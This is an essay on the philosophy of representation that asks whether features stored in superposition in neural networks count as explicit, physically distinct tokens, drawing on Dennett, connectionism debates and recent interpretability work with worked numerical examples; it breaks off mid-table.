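# Do features in superposition count as explicit, physically distinct representations?

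## What are explicit tokens, and what are features in superposition?

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something else, as a line on a map stands for a road. Most cognitive scientists think brains contain representations, and people who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, describe those networks as containing them too. Many of these researchers think a network represents far more properties than it has neurons because the representations overlap, with the same neurons taking part in many of them. They call this superposition. Philosophers of mind took an interest in overlap earlier, and a common view among them is that a mind or a machine holds a piece of information *explicitly* only if that piece has a physical item to itself. It is not obvious that anything in superposition does.

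### Content, vehicle and token

The content of a representation is what it is about, and the vehicle is the physical thing that carries that content. On a map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher writing for AI researchers, recommends this distinction because those researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as fur or a floppy ear, and for the part of the network that detects it. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the content, a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and to call the vehicle something else.

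"This text is in French" and "this text is a recipe" are clearly different contents. The dispute over superposition is about whether they have different vehicles, which the difference in content does not settle.

Philosophers also separate types from tokens. The sentence "the dog chased the cat" contains one word type, "the", in two tokens. A token is a particular physical occurrence, at a particular place and time, in ink or sound or electric charge. (Engineers use the same word for the chunks of text that a language model reads, which may be whole words or parts of words. Those are text tokens, and they are something else.)

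A story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Cummins (1986) examines in *Inexplicit Information*, shows what it means for a system to lack a token. The designer of a chess program complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early." Cummins adds that we should look for tokens in the running system, not the program text. A program with no line about queens might have a rule to bring out the highest-rated piece, and while applying that rule it might write down the goal of deploying the queen, which would be a token. But if the system never writes down such a goal, and the habit arises from, say, the order in which it considers its pieces, then the information is in the system, in some sense,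 without a token. Cummins calls such information "inexplicit" and remarks that "untokened" might be the better word.

### Dennett's three styles

In his 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett classified the ways a system can have information. A swimming pool can illustrate each one.

*A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation, which requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place in the system, an interpretation under which the object means something, and a mechanism for reading it. A sign on a swimming pool wall saying that children under eight must swim with an adult meets this definition. The sign is the physical object, English supplies the interpretation, and the lifeguard is the mechanism that reads it.

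A second rule, posted beside the first, lets each adult bring at most two children under eight. A father who comes alone with three five-year-olds must therefore keep at least one of them out of the water, though this isn't written on any sign. The pool's rules represent it implicitly, which for Dennett means that it is "implied logically by something that is stored explicitly". O'Brien and Opie find this category too loose to help explain a mind, because a logical consequence has no effects until something derives it. They prefer another of Dennett's terms, *potentially explicit*, for information that a system is actually able to make explicit.

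The third style is tacit representation, in which the know-how is in the way the system is built. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) gives the example of a good swimmer, who can do a flip-turn at the end of the lane without consulting any rule, written or remembered. Dennett's own example is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking anything up, because engineers laid out its circuits to conform to arithmetic. Spitzer points out that a calculator that worked from a stored table of sums would hold the same facts explicitly. The two calculators could give identical answers, so we have to look inside a system to tell which style it uses.

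Any system must have some tacit know-how. Dennett credits the argument for this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Following a written rule takes skill in applying rules, and if that skill consisted of further written rules, applying those would take more skill, and so on without end. So some mechanism in the system must work without consulting written rules.

O'Brien and Opie also give a much shorter account of explicitness, which they present as ordinary usage in cognitive science. Information is explicit when "each distinct item of data is encoded by a physically discrete object". Features in superposition are a test case for this definition. Their model case is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each symbol is a separate mark with a single meaning.

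Dennett's definition requires an object with physical structure, but it doesn't forbid two such objects from occupying the same parts. O'Brien and Opie's shorter gloss is stricter because it requires the objects to be discrete. Philosophers disagree about what makes objects discrete, and having separate locations is only the most obvious reading.

### Activations, weights and directions

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome, called its activation, to the next layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights until it does its task well.

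A neural network stores lasting information in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training, and temporary information in its activations. A language model computes new activations for every text token it reads and refines them from layer to layer using the surrounding text. Roughly, the weights hold what the network has learned about French in general, and the activations hold the fact that the current passage is in French.

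O'Brien and Opie count a stable pattern of activation as explicit, but they count the weights as only potentially explicit. Every weight contributes to every pattern the network can produce, so no stored item has a weight to itself. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon focused mainly on this shared storage when they argued in 1990 that if such networks are good models of the mind, there are no beliefs.

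The activations of one layer at one moment form a list of numbers called the activation vector. If the layer has two neurons, the vector can be drawn on a sheet of paper as an arrow from the centre to the point whose coordinates are the two activations. With three neurons, the arrow is in three-dimensional space. The same arithmetic applies to a layer with several thousand neurons, though nobody can picture the arrow.

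To find out how far an arrow reaches in some direction, one takes the dot product. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) is the direction that corresponds to French. When the activation vector is (3, 4), its dot product with that direction is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, a strong reading for French. When the activation vector is (4, −3), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so there is no reading for French, even though both neurons are about as far from zero as before. You couldn't tell the language of the text from either neuron alone.

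A direction of this kind is called a feature direction, and the network writes the feature's value along it in activation space. It is the natural candidate for the feature's vehicle. The network can read it easily, because a neuron in the next layer already takes a dot product when it multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to use directions. An older reason comes from the lists of numbers that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Olah concludes in *What is a Linear Representation?* that "Directions are the meaningful units."

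Finding a readable direction does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner ask for two kinds of evidence before they call a pattern of activation a representation. If a pattern is supposed to represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a simple classifier should be able to recover that information from the activations, and removing only that information should make the model choose the wrong verb forms. They add that one also needs a theory of what the pattern has the function of representing, because without one there is no sense in which the pattern could be mistaken.

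### More features than neurons

A few neurons each stand for one feature, but many do not. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. They could find no subtle property that these have in common. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be the exception in large language models.

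Directions partly explain this. If features lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons, each neuron will respond a little to several features. Features can share neurons without interfering with each other. Besides the French direction (0.6, 0.8), the two-neuron layer has room for a second direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). Both features use both neurons, but changing one doesn't change the reading of the other.

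A third feature can't have a direction at right angles to the other two, because a flat sheet has only two perpendicular directions. In general, a layer has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than this by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which introduces errors that researchers call interference. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

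Two neurons are too few for "nearly", but they are enough to show the mechanism. Space three directions evenly around the sheet, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

| Feature | Direction | Reading when only French is present | Reading when law and recipe are both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | −1 |
| Law | (−0.97, 0.26) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recipe | (0.26, −0.97) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

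When the text is French and has neither of the other two features, the readings for those two are negative when they should be zero. A network that sets negative readings to zero therefore gets all three features right. When two features are present together, each reads at half its proper strength. So the scheme works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together. Most properties of text are sparse, since any given sentence lacks most of them.

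Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained very small networks to compress made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, for instance five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones, although they overlapped somewhat. A version of the network without the final step that cuts off negative values never stored extra features, however sparse they were. Because Elhage and colleagues had made up the features, they could check directly that the network in this case stored them in superposition, rather than having to infer it. They acknowledge that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

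If real networks do work this way, O'Brien and Opie's division between weights and activations no longer holds as they drew it. An activation vector in superposition represents French, law and whatever else is present simultaneously over the same neurons, whereas they maintained that "no activation pattern ever represents more than one distinct content". Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, had already allowed that two contents in current use might share all of their physical resources and might then have a single vehicle, though Steiner thought such complete overlap occurred mainly in stored knowledge.

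Lewis Smith (2024), who works on the interpretability of language models at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith uses Dennett's essay to attack the assumption that each piece of a network's knowledge must have its own direction. A network might move chess knights correctly using many small circuits and rules of thumb, without any feature for how knights move, and that knowledge would be tacit. But Smith thinks a feature that does have a direction in superposition is clearly an explicit representation in Dennett's sense. This is easy to accept on Dennett's long definition, but harder on the short one, which requires physically discrete objects.

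Researchers treat these features as separate items in practice. They list them using sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that search activation vectors for recurring directions. Smith mentions a list from the AI company Anthropic with room for 34 million entries. Researchers also alter features one at a time. When Anthropic amplified a single direction in its model Claude, the model began to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations about other things. But nobody can identify a neuron, or a group of neurons, that carries only the bridge feature, because the neurons that carry it also carry other features. Unlike a symbol on a Turing machine's tape, which has its own square, a feature in superposition has at most a direction to itself.

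## Why was shared storage thought to rule out separate tokens?

Around 1990, two groups of philosophers argued that a network that stores many items across the same neurons and weights has no separate token for any of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued this about beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued it about the parts of a thought, such as Jack and Jill in the thought that Jack loves Jill. Both groups were writing about connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, and relied on an idea of shared storage that the philosopher Tim van Gelder was then trying to define precisely.

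### What "distributed" means

Connectionists said that their networks used distributed representations, but disagreed about what this meant. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, reviews the meanings that van Gelder considered in a 1991 paper. Some people called a representation distributed if it took up many neurons rather than one. This definition is too weak to set connectionism apart, because its opponents believed in mental images, which would also take up many neurons. Others meant coarse coding, in which each neuron responds to a wide range of circumstances and only the pooled response of many neurons is precise.

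Van Gelder wanted something stronger and settled on superposition. Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be neurons, when several items are patterns of activity over the same neurons, or weights, when one set of weights stores many associations. Superposition in this sense comes in degrees, since two items may share all or only some of their resources. Shared resources can also hold only a limited number of items. For example, a Hopfield network, an early memory network that stores patterns in the weights between its neurons, can hold fewer than one memory for every five neurons.

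This definition is broader than the one researchers use for current networks, because it doesn't require more features than neurons. Van Gelder would count two perpendicular features in a two-neuron layer as superposed if each uses both neurons. The arguments of 1990 are about this kind of sharing, whether or not the layer has more features than neurons.

In an earlier dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder described a distributed scheme as one in which a single point in the space of representations represents many contents at once. He concluded that such schemes are incompatible with symbolic schemes, as cognitive scientists usually define them. If one point carries all the contents, there seems to be only one vehicle and therefore only one token.

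Sharing alone can't be enough to merge tokens. The LibreTexts chapter points out that older symbolic models share resources too. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes joined by labelled links, the same node for fur may be part of what the model stores about dogs and about cats. Nobody concludes that the model has a single entry for both animals, because each animal also has its own node. So the argument against separate tokens depends on a case in which no part belongs to one item alone, and Ramsey and his colleagues built one.

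### Networks A and B

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from three assumptions that ordinary people make about beliefs and desires: that they are functionally discrete, that they have content, and that they cause behaviour and other beliefs and desires. They call these assumptions, taken together, propositional modularity. A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it, or if it can be active or idle, independently of the others.

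In their example of losing a belief, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They accept that beliefs depend on one another, since nobody could have this one without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. But on the common-sense view, once Henry has that background, he can gain or lose the belief on its own.

They illustrate the difference between active and idle beliefs with the film detective Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief would be enough to show him that the butler is lying. If he draws that conclusion, he may have reasoned from the hotel, from the train or from both, and common sense assumes there is usually a fact about which it was. He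 may have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief in his reasoning today.

Most models of memory before connectionism fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, so a modeller can delete one proposition and leave the rest alone. It also makes sense to ask which propositions a particular search activated, because a search might finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

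Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with connectionist models that meet three conditions. The models spread their information widely over the weights. Their hidden units, the neurons between input and output, can't naturally be interpreted as symbols. And their builders offer them as accounts of thinking itself that compete with semantic networks, not as descriptions of how a semantic network might be implemented. Ramsey and colleagues call hidden units without a symbolic interpretation "subsymbolic", a term they borrow from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Smolensky wrote in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the numbers in such a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

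Their own example, Network A, has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Each proposition is encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for what it has. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified some propositions that were not in the training set, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

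Network A has stored the information that dogs have fur, in the sense that it gives the correct answer to that question. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights, plus a bias (a fixed number added to a unit's total) for each hidden and output unit. Many of these numbers contribute to the answer about dogs and fur, and the same numbers contribute to the answers about cats and fish. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part or state of the network represents any one proposition. They go further and say that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, there would be no fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

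Network B was trained in the same way as Network A, but with one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node and its links. But Networks A and B differ throughout, and nothing among the differences stands out as the belief that fish have eggs.

Comparing Networks A and B gives only weak evidence about what one more proposition adds, because training normally begins from random weights, and two networks trained on exactly the same propositions from different starting points would also differ throughout. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, also changes the numbers at every affected position without changing any answers. A better test would be to take the finished Network A and teach it about fish eggs. The differences between A and B do support another complaint, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to Fodor. In common-sense psychology,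 people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group, about whom psychologists might find general laws. But networks that store the same information seem to have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, beyond giving the right answer.

The last step of the argument is from networks to people. A theory can be wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about how the planets move. But chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning objects released, because the chemistry that replaced it contained nothing similar enough to count as phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case and that the verdict is "bound to be a judgment call". The philosopher William Lycan would keep the word "belief" for whatever information-bearing state psychologists eventually find, even if it had few of the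 properties that people now ascribe to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by such a generous standard, phlogiston also exists and is oxygen.

They conclude that if models of this kind give the best account of human memory, then beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. They take no position on whether the models are right, and they expect some readers to argue in reverse that, since beliefs do exist, connectionism should be rejected.

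### A hidden code

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that the propositions in Network A have separate codes that are hard to see. Their critics compared the network to a computer running a word processor. The computer may break a sentence into pieces and store them at scattered memory addresses, so someone looking through the memory would struggle to find the sentence. But a person who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave every other one intact.

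They conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a hidden code, and wrote that if someone discovered one, "our argument would be seriously undermined". But they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely, and that its mere possibility did not threaten their argument.

The word processor shows that a functionally discrete item needn't be in one piece. It doesn't show that such an item can share its storage, because each memory address still holds part of only one sentence. A very small network can show this. Suppose it has two inputs and one output, and that the inputs are (0.6, 0.8) when the question is whether dogs have fur and (0.8, −0.6) when it is whether cats have paws. An output of 1 means yes, and an output of 0 means that the network has no information. Adding the two input vectors together gives a suitable pair of weights, (1.4, 0.2):

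- dogs and fur: 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1
- cats and paws: 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1

Both weights store both facts. Subtracting (0.8, −0.6) removes the fact about cats and leaves (0.6, 0.8). Both weights change substantially, but the output for dogs is still 1, while the output for cats is now 0. The question that was supposed to make no sense also has an answer. When the network is asked about dogs, the part of the weights that stores the fact about cats contributes 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so it has no effect on the output.

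This works because the two input vectors are at right angles and the output is a plain sum. The small network shows that two facts can share every weight and still be separable. In Network A, the contributions of different propositions don't simply add up, because it has only four hidden units and they apply a nonlinear function to their totals.

Early critics looked for hidden order in trained networks. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1990 that Ramsey and colleagues were looking at the wrong level of description. One of his examples was NETtalk, which learns to turn written English into speech sounds. Its weights show no obvious pattern, and training from a different random start produces different weights. Its builders applied cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar items, to the patterns of activity in its hidden layer. The vowels fell into one large group and the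 consonants into another, and networks with quite different weights gave much the same grouping. So networks that look unrelated weight by weight may still have something in common, and perhaps Networks A and B do too.

This is a good answer to the complaint that such networks have nothing describable in common, but it helps less with discreteness. The clusters sort patterns of activity, and Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected the idea that beliefs are such patterns, because a belief lasts for years and a pattern disappears with the next input. Finding a cluster also doesn't show how to remove one proposition from the weights.

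Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) challenged the inference from shared storage to joint activity. They took the argument to assume that whenever the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offered a concrete counterexample which, if it works, shows that items can be stored together without all acting together, as the two-weight network above also shows. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this doesn't meet the burden of proof, because a counterexample shows that some network has separate, independently active items, and they had asked for reasons to think that ordinary trained networks do.

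Sparse dictionary learning looks like the kind of evidence they were asking for. It starts with many activation vectors from a trained network in ordinary use, then searches for a set of directions that lets each vector be approximated as a sum of only a few of them. Nobody designs this code in advance, and it can't be read off individual neurons. If the method succeeds, a researcher can say that the direction for French was active on a passage and the direction for legal language was not, which is the kind of statement that Ramsey and colleagues thought meaningless for Network A. Since each vector is roughly a sum, the researcher can also subtract one direction's contribution, much as the owner of the word processor can erase one sentence. Anthropic says it cares about superposition because it needs to split representations into independent components.

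A dictionary of features is only a candidate for a functionally discrete code. It describes activations, whereas the 1990 argument was mainly about what a network stores in its weights. Most entries also seem to stand for properties, such as being in French, while Clouseau's beliefs are whole propositions, such as that the hotel is closed. A critic may also suspect that the method imposes these entries on the network. But Ramsey and colleagues said they had no serious reason to think networks like theirs contained a functionally discrete code, and that would be hard to say about language models now.

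### Jack, Jill and the parts of a sum

The other argument came out of a dispute about how thoughts are built. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack, which they called systematicity. Systematicity is easy to explain if thoughts are made of parts, as sentences are made of words, because the same parts can go together in a different order. The view that thoughts are built this way is called the language of thought hypothesis, and its supporters call themselves classicists. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that connectionists either can't explain systematicity or explain it by making mental processes sensitive to the parts of representations, in which case their networks are merely a way of running a language of thought.

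A network that simply adds the vector for Jack to the vector for Jill gets the same total whether Jack loves Jill or Jill loves Jack. Smolensky's tensor product method avoids this by also giving a vector to each role, such as subject and object. It multiplies every number in the vector for a person (the "filler") by every number in the vector for that person's role. Multiplying the vector for Jack by the vector for subject, for example, represents Jack as the subject. The network then adds up the products. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) explains the method with three roles, including one for the verb, but two are enough to show how it works.

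Let Jack be (1, 2) and Jill (2, −1). Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Then:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack as subject | (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Jill as object | (2×1, 2×(−1), −1×1, −1×(−1)) | (2, −2, −1, 1) |
| Jack loves Jill | sum of the two rows above | (3, −1, 1, 3) |
| Jill loves Jack | same method, roles exchanged | (3, 1, 1, −3) |

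The two thoughts now have different vectors, and the network can recover who does what. We can find the subject of (3, −1, 1, 3) by splitting the vector into the pairs (3, −1) and (1, 3), taking the dot product of each pair with the subject role, and dividing by 2. The result is (1, 2), which is Jack. The same steps with the object role give (2, −1), which is Jill. Any network that can build one of the two thoughts from these parts can build the other.

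Fodor and McLaughlin object that the summed pattern doesn't contain a token of "Jack". Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition, on which one expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where tokening an expression means producing a token of it. For example, anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" also writes "Jack". But when four neurons have the activations 3, −1, 1 and 3, no neuron or group of neurons has the component pattern (1, 1, 2, 2). That pattern exists in the calculation that led to the sum, and may have existed at an earlier moment, but the network doesn't produce it whenever it produces the sum. Fodor and McLaughlin call such components "imaginary".

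They think this matters because something with no token can't cause anything. If Jack has no token in the vector, no process can respond to the presence of Jack, and the components can't explain why thinking respects the structure of thoughts. They grant that tensor products have constituents in an extended sense, but they accuse Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. (A library's shelf mark can stand for a book with three chapters without having three parts.)

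They add that a vector has no unique set of components. The sum (3, −1, 1, 3) is also (3, 0, 1, 0) plus (0, −1, 0, 3). These are valid products if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead of the original ones, but the fillers are then (3, 1) and (−1, 3), neither of which is Jack or Jill. The four activations fit both decompositions equally well.

Guarini answers that sentences have the same problem. "Jack loves Jill" can be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine avoids this mistake because it is built to split sentences at the spaces, and a tensor product network can likewise be built to split vectors into the right fillers and roles. This answer seems right for a network whose designer chose the roles, but it doesn't help much with a trained network, where nobody chose them and the right split is still unknown.

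Guarini still agrees with Fodor and McLaughlin on the main point, that the parts of a tensor product aren't tokened along with the whole. But Guarini thinks this helps connectionism, because it means that a network using tensor products can be systematic without implementing a language of thought.

Smolensky's own reply distinguishes two levels of description. At the lower level there are only neurons and their activities. At the higher level, he writes, "these same representations constitute symbolic structures". The exact laws hold at the lower level, so predicting precisely what the network will do next requires the activity of each neuron. A description in terms of Jack, Jill and their roles is only approximately right. In a classical machine, by contrast, the symbols themselves obey exact rules. Fodor and McLaughlin reply that finer levels always exist, down to molecules and quarks,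 and that this doesn't make the higher ones illegitimate. Guarini thinks they miss the point, because the higher-level description of Smolensky's network would be incomplete even if no hardware fault ever disturbed the symbols.

An experiment in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers 1993) partly tests whether untokened parts can guide a process. A first network learned to compress 250 short sentences, half active ("John loves Michael") and half passive ("Michael is loved by John"), into activity over 13 neurons. A second network was trained on 75 of the 125 active-passive pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into those for its passive. It was right on all 50 remaining pairs, and a network trained in the reverse direction did equally well. So a process can transform a sentence according to its structure without first unpacking it into words. However, the design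 doesn't prevent the second network from partly separating the words in its hidden layer, and the sentences were all of one simple form.

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated a demonstration of this sort. They argued that it isn't enough for a network to be systematic, because human thought is systematic as a matter of law, and one could just as easily wire a network that could think one thing only if it could also think something unrelated. Chalmers replies that brains could have been wired differently too, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. Neither side persuaded the other. The connectionist paper *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major classicist had conceded in print, and Fodor was still arguing in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution didn't work.

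Some philosophers who were friendlier to the language of thought questioned whether explicit tokens mattered. Aydede argues that a language of thought needs structured representations and processes that respond to that structure, and that whether the parts have explicit tokens is a detail of how the system is built. If so, Smolensky's network has a language of thought without explicit tokens. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, is stricter and requires the parts of a symbol to be parts in space or time. On this view, a ball's being round isn't part of its being round and red, because both states are in the same place. Lormand allows that a mind might combine ideas as simultaneous states of one object, but doubts that an object could have enough compatible states for a large vocabulary. The superposition hypothesis proposes one way for an object to have very many such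 states, provided that only a few are active at a time.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) provides data on this dispute from full-sized language models. Zhang and McCoy gave several models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They then fitted sums of filler-role products to the activation vectors, after a linear transformation. The fit accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in models that specialise in summarising text as vectors, and more than 60 per cent in general language models. From the fitted sums they could also calculate a working sparse autoencoder, with one dictionary entry for each pairing of a word with a role, such as "actor" as subject. These entries responded to their own pairings almost as reliably as the entries of autoencoders trained with the right answers supplied,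 and slightly more reliably in several models. So at least some dictionary entries may be the components that Fodor and McLaughlin called imaginary.

Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used a single sentence pattern, so their results don't show which split is right in general. And 77 occupations in two roles are far too few to fill a layer with thousands of neurons. But they also tested whether the components affect what a model does. Copying an activation from one prompt into another can make a model name the linguist where it would have named the actor. When they instead constructed the replacement activation by exchanging only the subject component, the effects on the models' answers were almost the same as when they copied the whole activation, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models. It is hard to call a component imaginary when exchanging it changes the answer.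 Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that every such exchange replaces one complete vector with another, and that the complete vector causes the entire effect.

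## What would make one token physically distinct from another?

O'Brien and Opie call information explicit only if each item has a "physically discrete object" to itself. In a reply, *Does explicitness help?*, Church (1999) asked what such an object would be in a brain. Must the neurons that encode an item encode nothing else? Must they be next to each other? Or is it enough that they fire in a pattern unique to that item?

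These conditions can come apart. When a computer scatters a sentence over its memory, the sentence has addresses to itself, but they aren't adjacent. A feature in superposition has no neurons to itself, though it may have a pattern. Writers on explicit representation have wanted at least five different things from physically distinct tokens:

| Test | An item passes if |
|---|---|
| Spatial distinctness | it has a physical part of the system to itself, such as its own neuron |
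| Separate readability | a simple, fixed operation recovers its value, whatever the values of the other items |
| Unique decomposition | the physical state settles whether the item is present, and how strongly |
| Separate alterability | its value can change while the values of the other items stay the same |
| Selective causal role | it can produce an effect while another item is present but contributes nothing to that effect |

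### Who asks for which test

O'Brien and Opie wanted a strict definition because they were trying to explain consciousness. They proposed that conscious experience is the explicit representation of information in the brain, so they needed a sharp line between what a brain represents explicitly and the rest of its knowledge. They drew that line between activations and weights.

O'Brien and Opie (1997), in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, explain that other parts of the system "read" a stable pattern of activation in the sense that its exact profile determines how it affects them. The weights hold no such separate items, and all the knowledge in them is causally active whenever the network responds to an input. So on O'Brien and Opie's account, the weights fail two tests, spatial distinctness and selective causal role. The two-weight network with its facts about dogs and cats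 showed that the second failure doesn't follow from the first.

Patterns of activation count as discrete partly because a network has only one at a time, and the next input produces a new pattern that replaces it. Two patterns present at the same time must be in different networks, of which the brain has many. But the features in an activation vector are all in the same layer at the same moment, so O'Brien and Opie would have to treat the whole vector as one representation with one complex content, such as "a legal text in French".

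The philosopher Hugh Clapin, in a commentary published with O'Brien and Opie's 1999 article, described a network that doesn't fit this picture. Its input neurons form two groups that receive different inputs, and the pattern over the hidden neurons represents both inputs at once.

Church doubted that discreteness contributed anything to the theory. Stored knowledge also consists in particular states of particular neurons, so Church asked why it doesn't count as a discrete object too. And if "explicit" just means active, then stored knowledge is explicit whenever the relevant neurons are active. Church suspected that the stability of a pattern mattered instead, perhaps because only a stable event can have a stable causal role.

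Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, put the emphasis on use. As Steiner summarises the argument, Kirsh began with words on a page. A word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when someone moves it, has a definite meaning, and is immediately intelligible to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh thought it would be a mistake to expect exactly these properties of mental representations, and revised them into four conditions:

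- The system can easily separate one symbol from another.
- It is trivial to identify which symbol each one is.
- The system can read a symbol in constant time, which means that the number of steps doesn't grow with the amount of other material.
- What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes that it sets off in constant time.

Most of these conditions require that each token be separately readable with limited effort, though the last also concerns its causal role. The limit matters because a powerful enough decoder can extract almost anything. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a cat, but finding out takes a lot of computation, whereas a neuron takes a dot product in one step.

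In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), Andy Clark drew on Kirsh to argue that we can't describe a code apart from the processes that use it. Clark treats explicitness as a matter of degree, so information is more explicit if a system can use it more easily and in more ways. Steiner objects that this confuses what is present in a system with what the system can access. A fact stored in the weights may be easy to use even when nothing in the system is currently carrying it. Steiner therefore requires a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry the content at that moment. This sounds similar to O'Brien and Opie's view, but Steiner thinks the distinctness can be functional and needn't involve stable boundaries in space.

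The two arguments from 1990 rely on other tests. Ramsey, Stich and Garon required separate alterability because they assumed that people can lose one belief at a time, and selective causal role because they assumed that people can hold a belief without using it. Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a vector has no unique set of parts, which amounts to requiring unique decomposition.

*In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) treats discreteness as optional for a representation. It defines a mediating state as an internal state that carries information and that a system uses in pursuing its goals. The metal strip in a thermostat qualifies because its curvature varies with room temperature and the thermostat uses it to control the heating. A mediating state may also be enduring, discrete, compositional, abstract or rule-governed, but it needn't be any of these. Discrete parts,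 as the paper uses the term, have clear boundaries and make localisable, precise contributions to a larger state.

They think a lot of cognition may not need discrete parts. For example, what matters about a cup depends on the context. It may be how well the cup insulates coffee, or its design when it is part of a ceremony. But other tasks seem to need discrete parts. People who compare a car with a motorcycle can say that both have wheels and that the car has more. A network that compares two whole vectors by their dot product gets only a single number for overall similarity, which doesn't show where the similarity lies. That may be enough to find synonyms but not antonyms, because the opposite of a word is neither the nearest word nor the farthest. "Up" is much more like "down" than like "giraffe". In these examples the system needs to read parts separately, but the definition of discreteness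 also mentions their location.

### Two features on two neurons

A small example shows how the tests come apart. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. French has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and law has the direction (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles. (The exact number is 1 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.707, and the results below use the exact value.)

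If a passage has a value of 2 for French and 1 for law, the activations are:

- first neuron: 2 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.71 ≈ 2.12
- second neuron: 2 × 0.71 − 1 × 0.71 ≈ 0.71

Taking the dot product of (2.12, 0.71) with each direction recovers the values 2 and 1. The next table shows what happens when one feature changes.

| Values | First neuron | Second neuron | French reading | Law reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
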